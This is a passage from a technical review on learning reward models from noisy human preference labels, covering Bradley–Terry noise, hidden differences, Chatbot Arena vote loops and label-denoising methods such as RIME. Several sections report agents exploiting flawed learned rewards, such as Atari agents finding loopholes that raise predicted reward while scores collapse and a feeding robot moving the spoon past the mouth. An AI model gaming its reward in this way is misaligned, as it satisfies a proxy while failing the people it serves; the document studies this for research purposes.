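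In the noisy version of the experiment, each label was drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels disagreed with the large model's ranking. If each label had the same 33.6% chance of being flipped instead, no estimated reward gap could exceed 0.68. Bradley–Terry noise imposes no such ceiling, because pairs with a large reward gap keep nearly all their correct labels and the training loss is built on the same noise model.

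Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without label noise. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Because the researchers fitted a separate starting level and slope for each condition, these percentages measure only how well the curve's shape matches the results. Noise could still have lowered the reward at every data size.

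The slow growth suggests why noise can do little harm in a large data set. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm only from 2.53 to 3.55. On close pairs, a 20% slip rate has the same effect as losing 64% of the labels, which would lower the value for 300,000 comparisons from 3.55 to 3.40. This holds only for noise that acts like a shortage of labels, not for a bias that all the labels share.

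Their proof relies on averaging over a fixed set of answers, comparing every pair once and ranking the answers by their share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set could contain 774 answers with 773 comparisons each, enough to keep the standard error of each share below two percentage points. In the experiment, however, the pairs didn't overlap, so any averaging had to come from the reward model generalising across similar answers.

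### Fifty people per pair

Real labels don't have to follow any of these noise models. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with those of an error-free teacher on three tasks for a simulated two-legged walker: standing, walking and running. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent received 1,000 labelled pairs over ten rounds, with the last round 190,000 steps into a 500,000-step training run.

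The scores below compare each agent with one trained on the true reward, which would score 1:

| Task | Until the last round: human labels | Until the last round: simulated | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Running | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well until the last round, after which those trained on human labels fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to give useful guidance once the robot's behaviour is close to the goal. This fits the evidence that people make more mistakes on close pairs.

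Random error is probably not the whole explanation, though, because taking the majority of fifty removes most of it. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the majority would be right about 76% of the time at a reward gap of 0.2 and almost always at a gap of 1. Many of the remaining disagreements with the formula may arise because people have a different idea of the task. For example, the agent that learned the walking task from human labels ran, with both feet off the ground at once.

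Agents trained on human labels also scored higher at the start. After the first round, when both kinds of labeller had judged the same pairs of mostly random movements, these agents scored 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for agents trained on simulated labels. Perhaps people gave credit for promising movements that the formula undervalued. Labels that contradict the formula can therefore help an agent score well on it. Metcalf and colleagues found that human and simulated labels didn't need to agree closely to produce similar behaviour.

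Training only on pairs with high agreement between people did not meaningfully improve the agents, possibly because the majority vote had already removed most of the random error. Filtering would also tend to remove close pairs, which an agent needs in order to refine behaviour that is already good. Filtering might help more when only one person labels each pair, but this experiment didn't test that.

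### How an agent can succeed with a noisy reward

An agent needs a reward that ranks good behaviour above bad. Getting the large differences right can be enough for that, even if the reward is inaccurate for some clips. In the racing game Enduro, points accumulate with speed, so similar clips often differ by a single point. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model failed to learn many of these small differences, but it did learn that crashes are bad, and the agent played well.

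Small errors can also cancel over a long run. In the game Q\*bert, the reward learned from human labels didn't distinguish well between short clips in which the character covered one tile and those in which it covered two, but over 1,000 steps it tracked the score closely. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.2 more reward per step than another, and the estimate of that difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 at each step. After 25 steps, the true total difference is 5 and the typical error is also 5. After 1,000 steps, the true difference is 200 and the typical error is about 32.

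Errors in the same direction don't cancel like this. If the reward model overrates a useless movement by 0.2 at every step, the total error after 1,000 steps is 200, as large as the true difference in the example.

Training also pushes the agent towards behaviours whose rewards are overestimated. If 1,000 equally good behaviours have estimated rewards with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 too high on average. The agent will choose that behaviour even though it is no better than the others. The agent may also choose a harmful behaviour if its reward is overestimated.

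Optimising harder against a flawed reward can therefore make the true result worse. Aouad and colleagues recommend limiting how far training moves a language model from its starting point, and letting that limit grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When a reward model picks the best of several answers, this means the number of candidates should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

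For agents that act in an environment, new labels can correct the errors that training exposes. When Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. When labelling continued during training, labellers could mark down a loophole soon after the agent began to use it. Even then, scores sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

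## When does the estimated reward rank things wrongly?

Labelling errors that occur at the same rate on every pair shrink the estimated reward gaps but keep the items in the right order. The order can go wrong when people notice some differences much more easily than others.

Suppose a robot waiter can take two routes past a hot pan. Clips of the two routes look alike, and the robot delivers the drink equally fast on both. On one route, though, its elbow passes so close to the pan's handle that it would knock the pan over about once in a hundred runs. If an accident reduces the reward by 300 points, this route is worth 3 points less on average. Most labellers don't notice the elbow, and only 54% choose the safer route. An analyst who assumes β = 1 will estimate a reward gap of 0.15, the same as for two routes that are almost equally good.

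Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the items are close in value from pairs that are hard to judge because a large difference is hidden. Both produce choices near 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both a small reward gap. Treating the two kinds of pair alike matters most when the hidden difference is something like a rare accident or a fluent answer that is subtly misleading.

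### A scale factor for each pair

Xing's model gives each pair its own scale factor and adds a default:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

Here $R$ is the reward a person would assign after considering everything relevant. The scale factor β is low when the difference between the two items is hard to notice. The default η is a pull towards one option regardless of the reward gap, such as a habit of choosing the clip on the left. If the two routes differ in reward by 3, β is 0.05 and η is 0, the log-odds are 0.15.

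The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best strategy gives log-odds equal to the gap divided by κ, plus a term for how often the person chooses each option overall. β is therefore 1/κ, so it is low when a difference is hard to find. The theory describes choices in one state of the facts, but Xing assumes that the same formula holds for overall choice rates. The theory makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

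### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Now suppose there are three routes with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Routes B and C follow the same path, so people easily see that the robot splashes the drink in C. Route A follows a different path, which makes it harder to compare with either. There are no defaults. The numbers are Xing's, with a small quantity ε set to 0.4:

| Pair | True gap | β | Log-odds for the better route | People who choose it |
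|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 (ε) | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 (ε) | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 (5ε) | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. To fit a single reward, fix C at 0 and call the other two rewards $x$ for A and $y$ for B. If people judge each pair equally often and the choice rates are close to 50%, the Bradley–Terry fit is nearly the same as a least-squares fit to the log-odds. It minimises

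$$(x - y - \varepsilon)^2 + (x - \varepsilon)^2 + (y - 5\varepsilon)^2$$

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ are both zero, which gives two equations:

$$2x - y = 2\varepsilon \qquad\qquad 2y - x = 4\varepsilon$$

The first equation gives $y = 2x - 2\varepsilon$. Substituting this into the second gives $3x = 8\varepsilon$, so $x = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $y = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the estimated rewards are 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B. The exact Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.98 and 1.11. The two fits differ because 88% is too far from 50% for the approximation to be accurate. Both fits rank B first, although 60% of people chose A over B.

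The fit ranks B first because it adds up each route's log-odds against the other two. A's total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and B's is −0.4 + 2.0 = 1.6. B's obvious win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins, and collecting more labels in the same proportions makes the wrong ranking more certain.

The ranking also depends on how often the researchers show each pair. In the least-squares version, A comes first if people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

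### When can any reward fit the choices?

A single reward can fit all the choice rates only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. For the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the sum is $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$, where each reward cancels. Xing also proves the converse, that a single reward fits all the choice rates if every loop adds up to zero. An analyst can then set one item's reward to zero and find any other by adding log-odds along a path of comparisons, because every path gives the same answer.

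In the example, the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. For the sum to be zero, 92% of people would have to choose A over C, not 60%. The least-squares fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, missing each of the three log-odds by 0.67. The squared misses make up 31% of the total squared log-odds. This is the cyclic share, the part of the data that no single reward can represent.

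*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that, if choice rates depend only on differences between scores, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Here, A would have to beat C at least 88% of the time. Replacing the logistic curve with another one therefore doesn't help. Choices can break this rule even when the majorities form a consistent ranking, as they do here.

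If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, all loops add up to zero and the fitted reward is the true one in different units. But loops can also add up to zero when the fitted reward is wrong.

### A bias that fits perfectly

Suppose β is 1 for all three pairs, but the robot moves very smoothly in route B, which adds 1.5 to B's log-odds against any other route. A's log-odds against B are then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, B's against C are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and A's against C are still 2. The log-odds around the loop add up to −0.5 + 2.5 − 2 = 0, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. The fitted rewards are 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

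If people prefer smooth movement equally in every comparison, that preference affects the labels in the same way as extra reward, so it can't be detected from the fit. Shuffling the clips between left and right cancels a preference for one side of the screen, but not a preference for smoothness, because a clip is equally smooth on either side. Whether this preference is a bias depends on whether people would still value smoothness after thinking about it.

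A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature from labels that contain no bias. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences for each of three robot tasks. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
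|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most training clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave even higher rewards when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. In all three tasks, the failing robots received higher learned rewards than the successful ones. Noisy labels, irrelevant features and missing information about the robot's state could make this misranking worse.

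A reward model can also miss differences in reward when it lacks information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) point out in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that two histories can end in the same observation but have different expected rewards. A reward model that sees only that observation must give both histories the same score.

### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

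Choice rates depend only on the sum of the default and β times the gap. Many combinations give the log-odds of 0.15 that people produced for the two routes past the pan:

| What is going on | Default | β | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routes are close in value | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| A large difference is hidden | 0 | 0.05 | 3 |
| The routes are equally good, but one looks nicer | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
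| The more popular route is worse | 0.45 | 0.1 | −3 |

A million more labels would measure the 0.15 very precisely without ruling out any row.

Xing proves that this holds for whole sets of comparisons. Any proposed rewards fit the choice rates exactly under some set of defaults. Even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority choice in each pair will fit if each pair can have its own β. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the choices among the three routes as well as 2, 1 and 0 do. Training a larger neural network on the labels can't show which rewards are right, and a Bayesian prior favors some over others only by adding an assumption. Economists face the same problem. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, notes that ordinary choice data mix up how much people value options with how well they perceive them.

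Hidden differences also undermine methods that select the pairs with the least certain outcomes for labeling. Near an even split, a label at β = 0.05 carries 1/400 as much information about the gap as a label at β = 1, because Fisher information is proportional to β².

### Loops in chatbot votes

Xing tested whether real choices break the loop rule, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed language models. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and then dropped pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left. Xing kept the largest connected group that remained, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

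The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone would produce some loops, so Xing fitted the Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 data sets from it. The simulated data sets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The result also held when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008).

The misfit is small. The best single set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. Near an even split, the smaller loss corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in a pair's win rate. No individual loop stood out, and the evidence of misfit weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. It disappeared when Xing also included pairs with few votes.

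The test shows that no single score per model fits these votes exactly, but it doesn't show that limited attention is the reason. In the simplest version of that explanation, similar models are hard to tell apart, so votes between them should be closer to even than their scores predict. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this in 1.8 million Arena votes, where votes between similar models were more lopsided than predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

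Pairwise votes alone can't show which pairs have an unusual β. Before looking at any votes, Bakshi and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by how the two models were related, then estimated one β for each group. β was 1.37 times as high for two versions of the same model as for unrelated models, 1.26 times as high for two sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times as high for other models from the same company. When they counted ties, the ratio for two versions of the same model fell to about 1.2.

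Thurstone's theory offers an explanation. If a voter's errors about two similar answers tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel in the comparison. A correlation of 0.47 between the errors would reduce the noise enough to raise β by a factor of 1.37. Two clips of a robot taking the same path may likewise be easier to compare than two clips of different paths, as in the three-route example.

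These results support the idea that β differs between pairs, but they don't show whether people miss important differences. Nobody knows the true gap between two Arena answers, so an error that every voter overlooked would not show up in the votes. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for differences in β also had little effect on the ranking of the models. No related models swapped places, and no model moved by more than three ranks. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, which limits how much a correction for related models can change the ranking.

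### People who disagree can produce the same loops

Pooling votes from people with different tastes can break the loop rule even if everyone notices every difference. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If each snack had a single score, the last figure would have to be at least 84%.

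One explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. Another is that people have fixed preferences that differ from person to person. Suppose 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks, 23% rank them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's, 16% rank them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat, and 3% rank them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. This mixture reproduces all three choice rates exactly. Si found that differences in taste explained the data better than difficulty of comparison did, both in this experiment and in one where people judged the similarity of images.

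The example of the three routes past the pan can be read the same way. If 60% of people rank them A, B, C, 28% rank them B, C, A, and 12% rank them C, B, A, the choice rates are 60%, 60% and 88%, as before. Putting B first is then less clearly a mistake, because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks items by Borda count, the average rate at which an item beats the others. B averages 64% and A averages 60%, so the model ranks B first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this rule as favouring options that many people find acceptable over those with the most intense support. The same choice rates could come from people who all share the rewards 2, 1 and 0, in which case ranking B first is an error, or from people who want different things, in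 which case it is a reasonable compromise.

Some patterns do distinguish the explanations. Suppose 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, but only 60% choose A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would hold both of the first two preferences and so would choose A over C. Si shows that no mixture of people whose choice rates depend only on reward gaps can produce this pattern, so some comparisons must be harder than others. But difficulty alone can't explain a cycle in which two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Three equal groups with different rankings can produce that cycle.

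In Arena votes, it is hard to separate differences between voters from differences between the pairs of responses they judge. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its data don't identify the voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that if users want different things from a chatbot, there may be no single measure of quality to estimate.

Pooling across prompts is another complication, because related models tend to do well on the same prompts. Bakshi and colleagues had language models choose the best of three answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer shouldn't change the odds between the answers from models A and B. When they pooled all prompts, replacing an unrelated third answer with one from a near-copy of model A raised the log-odds of choosing B's answer over A's by 0.10. Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03, with an interval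 that included zero. Some of the apparent effect of similarity may therefore come from pooling.

### Labellers with different reliability

β can also vary between pairs because different people judge them. If a careful labeller compares B with C while careless ones compare A with B and C, their labels can reproduce the misleading results for the three routes even though no difference is hidden.

Recording who gave each label helps with this. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rewards together with each worker's reliability, β, without test questions whose answers are known. β ranges from −1 for someone who systematically reverses the ranking to 1 for a reliable worker, with 0 for someone who clicks at random. When two workers judge the same pairs, the ratio of their log-odds gives the ratio of their βs.

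This works because each worker has one β for all pairs. But if everyone overlooks the robot's elbow, the model still estimates a small gap between the two routes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, criticises using one fixed number per annotator, since people may be reliable on some subjects but not others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead lets β depend on measured characteristics, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the assumption about which characteristics matter.

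Methods that judge labellers' reliability by their agreement with each other, such as the one from Huang and colleagues, can make hidden differences even harder to find. If one labeller in ten notices the elbow and the others prefer the riskier route because it looks smoother, the attentive labeller will seem unreliable.

### Which measurements could tell the cases apart?

The most direct check is to mark the elbow and the pan handle in the clips and ask people to choose again. If the share who choose the safer route rises from 54% to 90%, the difference was probably hidden. If it stays near 54%, the routes are more likely to be close in value. This assumes that the markers bring β to about the same level for every pair. Researchers can partly test this by checking that the loops add up to nearly zero, as they should if the assumption holds and people agree. They would also need to mark harmless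 details in other clips, since a marker can suggest that something is wrong.

A video of one safe run can't show some risks, such as how often the robot knocks over the pan. Researchers could run each route a thousand times in a simulator, then show people the accident rates and ask them to choose between the routes.

Showing the clips in both orders measures one kind of default, the tendency to favour one side. If people choose A 65% of the time when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.62 and −0.20. Their average, 0.21, is the preference for A itself, and the remaining 0.41 is the effect of being on the left. The average can still include a liking for A's looks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using inconsistencies like this side effect to estimate how much of the variation in a reward comes from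 artefacts.

Response times can help distinguish a close pair from a careless labeller. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with a boundary of 1 who faces a gap of 0.2 chooses the better clip 60% of the time. A person with a boundary of 0.2 who faces a gap of 1 is equally accurate but decides 25 times as fast. Xing recommends recording response times for this reason. They are less useful when a careful person can't see the difference, because the evidence then builds up as slowly as it would for a close pair. In the experiment with rotated bars, the difference was always visible.

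*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the same drift-diffusion model to people who disagree. It shows that choices and response times together can recover the population's average preference without identifying anyone, if everyone has the same boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that binary labels alone aren't always enough for a reward model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, but that labels with response times are, if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes. Standard data sets for language models don't yet include response times.

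Asking people to pick the best of three items can reveal which items they value for similar reasons. Suppose A, B and C are equally popular, so every pair splits 50–50. If people's opinions of the three are unrelated, each wins a three-way choice a third of the time. If people who like B almost always like C as well, A wins about half the time, and B and C share the rest. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a model with normally distributed values, best-of-three choices can identify such correlations but no number of pairwise choices can. Adding a third option doesn't help when people miss a feature altogether, such as a robot's elbow in a video clip.

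## Which methods cope best with noisy labels?

Researchers can limit the effect of noisy labels on the reward model by choosing pairs that people can tell apart, removing or reversing suspect labels, or giving some labellers more weight than others. The robot studies mostly measure their gains against PEBBLE, a 2021 method in which the robot first explores on its own and the reward model is then trained as if every label were correct.

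### Pairs that people can tell apart

PEBBLE can select pairs for people to label by choosing those where the predictions of several reward models differ most. Mu and colleagues show that the two clips in these pairs tend to have nearly equal returns, because the logistic curve that converts a gap in return into a preference probability is steep near zero and flat at large gaps. If each model's estimate of a clip's return has a normal error with standard deviation 1, the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points when the true gap is 0, 18 when it is 2, and 1 when it is 6.

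The proof assumes that the models are equally uncertain about every clip. In practice, they may also disagree because a clip shows unfamiliar behaviour, and a pair containing such a clip can be easy for a person to judge.

In Mu and colleagues' own method, S-EPOA, the robot first practises a range of distinct behaviours, called skills, without any reward. A network then estimates the return of each skill under the current reward model. The method scores each candidate pair of clips, made with two different skills, as follows:

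$$\text{score} = (1 + \text{estimated difference in return}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement})$$

Disagreement and difference both run from 0 to 1. A pair with 1 for either quantity and 0 for the other scores 2. A pair with 0.6 for both scores 2.56, so the method would choose it instead.

Mu and colleagues tested this with their simulated labeller, who guesses on close pairs. What they call the error rate is the threshold for "close", which they set at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the recent average return. S-EPOA learned better than PEBBLE and three other methods on most of the four walking and running tasks. At a threshold of 0.3, its pairs were easier to tell apart, but not always by much:

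| Task | Pairs above the threshold: disagreement | Pairs above the threshold: S-EPOA | Implied wrong labels: disagreement | Implied wrong labels: S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 33% | 48% | 34% | 26% |
| Two-legged walker running | 24% | 46% | 38% | 27% |
| Four-legged robot walking | 36% | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Four-legged robot running | 25% | 29% | 37% | 36% |

Practice before labelling probably explains more of S-EPOA's improvement on the four-legged robot than its choice of pairs, which can't explain much because the share of wrong labels hardly changed. S-EPOA's robots practised for 500,000 to a million steps before any labelling, while PEBBLE's explored for 9,000. On the running task, this practice improved the results with either way of choosing pairs, and S-EPOA also learned faster when the labeller made no errors.

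Labels on easy pairs are predictable, so they provide little information about fine distinctions. This drawback doesn't show up with the simulated labeller, because its answers to close pairs are pure guesses. People who judged the rotated bars were right 76% of the time at the smallest gap. If people do as well on robot clips, avoiding close pairs throws away useful answers.

### Keeping, dropping and reversing labels

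*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters the labels without changing how pairs are chosen. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction early in training is more likely to be a mistake.

The filter starts from each label's cross-entropy loss. Suppose that, at the last update, every trusted label had a loss of at most 0.4, which means the model gave each of those labels a probability of at least 67%. If the model predicts new pairs equally well, it will give a wrong label a probability of at most 33%, so that label's loss will be at least 1.11.

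RIME sets its cut-off by adding an allowance for unfamiliar behaviour to this figure. The allowance is the standard deviation of the losses times a number that falls from 3 to 1 during training. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the cut-off falls from about 2.6 to 1.6. Labels with losses below the cut-off stay in the training data.

RIME reverses a label when its loss is above 6.9, which means the model gave the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand. It leaves out labels whose loss falls between the two limits, but it repeats the test at every training step, so a label left out at one step can be used at a later one.

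The filter works badly if the reward model starts out untrained. RIME therefore trains the reward model, while the robot explores, to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus has little to do with the task, but training on it makes the start of labelling smoother. RIME can also keep the robot's estimates of how good its actions are, which PEBBLE discards when labelling starts.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with a simulated labeller who reverses each correct label with the same probability. These are averages over five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each:

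| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walking (return) | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah running (return) | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged robot walking (return) | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 50% | 86% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (success) | 19% | 52% |
| Hammering a nail (success) | 26% | 42% |

The filter and the warm start are more effective together than separately. At a 30% error rate, the walker's return was 431 with neither, 457 with the filter alone, 483 with the warm start alone and 741 with both.

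This kind of filter works well when every kind of pair has the same error rate and that rate is below one half. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones within each kind, so the model learns the pattern in the correct labels, and the wrong ones are noticeable because they don't fit it.

### Why a filter mistakes subtle pairs for errors

At a cut-off of 1.6, RIME drops a label only if the model scores the rejected option more than about 1.4 higher than the preferred one. Wrong labels therefore always pass when the model gives the two options similar scores.

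RIME can discard or reverse correct labels when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the model has learned from obvious cases that smooth movement is good, and it scores the smoother of the robot waiter's two routes 2 higher than the other. One labeller notices that the elbow passes close to the hot pan on the smoother route and chooses the other one. That label has a loss of 2.13, so RIME drops it. If the predicted gap were 7, RIME would reverse the label and count it as a vote for the dangerous route. A careless labeller who pressed the wrong key would have produced the same loss, so the loss alone can't distinguish a correct label from a mistake.

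Dropping labels that contradict the model's predictions also removes the evidence that could have corrected the model. After the next update, the model treats smoothness as even more reliable and is more likely to treat the next label from an attentive annotator as a mistake.

### When mistakes depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on mistakes that follow a pattern. A computer gave correct labels, and the researchers then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them according to different rules:

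| Type of noise | Labels most likely to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Any, with equal probability |
| Similarity | Those on clips with similar states and actions |
| Compressed similarity | The same, but a neural network summarises the clips before the comparison |
| Small margin | Those on pairs that the current reward model scores most nearly equal |
| Feature size | Those on clips that differ in torque, the turning force at the robot's joints |
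| Hybrid | Those with a high combined score for a small margin and one of the other features |

Li and colleagues also describe hidden details, such as a football barely visible in the picture. Their tests with reversed labels used torque for the walking robots and hand movement for the robot arms, so these tests don't directly measure what happens when labellers overlook something.

The table gives the average final return over five runs at 30% noise, first for RIME and then for PEBBLE:

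| Noise | Walker walking | Cheetah running | Four-legged robot walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
| Similarity | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| Compressed similarity | 663 / 196 | 369 / 490 | 230 / 185 |
| Small margin | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
| Feature size | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| Similarity and small margin | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |
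| Feature size and small margin | 338 / 216 | 403 / 356 | 130 / 149 |

RIME usually performed worse with patterned noise than with uniform noise. Across the three tasks and four noise levels, its return was lower with patterned noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. These comparisons include tests with noise that Li and colleagues designed to fall below RIME's cut-off.

They also conclude that methods without denoising can beat RIME in most settings. Their evidence is that RIME failed to come first among four methods in 94% of the cheetah tests, 63% of the walker tests and 56% of the tests on the four-legged robot. But a method exactly as good as its three rivals would fail to come first 75% of the time. Excluding tests with uniform noise, RIME had a higher average than PEBBLE in 20 of 28 walker tests and 24 of 28 tests on the four-legged robot, but in only 10 of 28 cheetah tests.

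On the cheetah task, though, when 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on similar clips with small margins, RIME's return was practically zero, while PEBBLE's was 280. So a filter can make a poor result much worse, even if it helps on most tasks.

Some of the rules are harsher than human error. A person who can't tell two clips apart guesses and is right half the time, but the small-margin rule reverses every label on the closest pairs. Random guesses cancel out, so the model learns a near-tie, which is close to the truth, whereas consistent reversals lead it to learn the wrong order. The rule therefore resembles a bias shared by all labellers more than it does uncertainty. Li and colleagues also tried several weightings for the noise that combines torque with small margins and kept the "optimum" one for each test. If that means the most damaging one for RIME, the comparison with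 PEBBLE is unfair to RIME.

Errors on similar clips can do little harm, as a separate experiment with vision-language models as labellers shows. The task was to balance a pole on a cart. The smallest model got 46% of its labels wrong, mostly on similar images, but the agent still reached a return of −201, where zero is best. With the same share of uniform errors, the return was −2,237. Two larger models made fewer errors, but agents trained on their labels did worse than agents trained with uniform noise at the same error rates. However, Li and colleagues ran each larger model only once.

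If we know which kinds of pairs tend to be mislabeled, we can leave them out of training. On the walker task with similarity noise, Li and colleagues ranked the pairs by how similar the clips were and dropped those most likely to be mislabeled. When they knew the share of wrong labels, training on the rest beat RIME at every noise level. Without knowing that share, keeping only the half least likely to be mislabeled helped at 30% and 40% noise. In practice, it is hard to find out which pairs people get wrong.

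Another option is to stop relying on individual pairs. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, put all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another. A network learns a summary of each set, and the reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the winners. One wrong label moves two clips into the wrong sets, which hardly changes either summary. Results stayed stable when the researchers added errors to 20% of the labels in human-labelled data, while some rival methods lost up to 73% of their return on particular data sets. At 40%, every method got worse. A drawback is that a mediocre clip joins the winners if it was compared with a terrible one.

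### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an expert

If the records show who gave each label, the analyst can estimate how reliable each labeller is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces β in the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate trust value for each expert. Training adjusts these values together with the reward, and they can be negative, like the worker reliability that Shejole and colleagues estimate. Trust rises for an expert whose labels mostly agree with the current reward model and moves towards zero for one whose labels are unrelated to it. It becomes negative for an expert who mostly disagrees, so that expert's vote for the left clip counts as a vote for the right one. An expert who reverses every answer is then as useful as one who is always right. The experts don't need to label the same pairs, because all their labels train the same reward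 network.

We can't tell from the labels alone which experts are reversing their answers. A gap of 2 with a trust of 1 gives an 88% chance that the expert will choose A, and so does a gap of −2 with a trust of −1. Changing the sign of every reward and trust value therefore leaves the predictions unchanged but trains the robot to do the opposite. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust for everyone and a reward of zero, so that the first update follows the majority.

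In simulations without a robot, this method recovered the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and a fourth who tended to give reversed answers, and in all 200 runs when the fourth answered at random. With a large random starting reward, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with the expert who tended to reverse answers and 18% with the one who answered at random.

The method also trained better robots when one expert in four gave reversed answers. In the sweeping task, it succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never. The cheetah's return was about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best of the other methods. The margins were smaller when the fourth expert answered at random. RIME wasn't designed for this test, since it ignores who gave each label.

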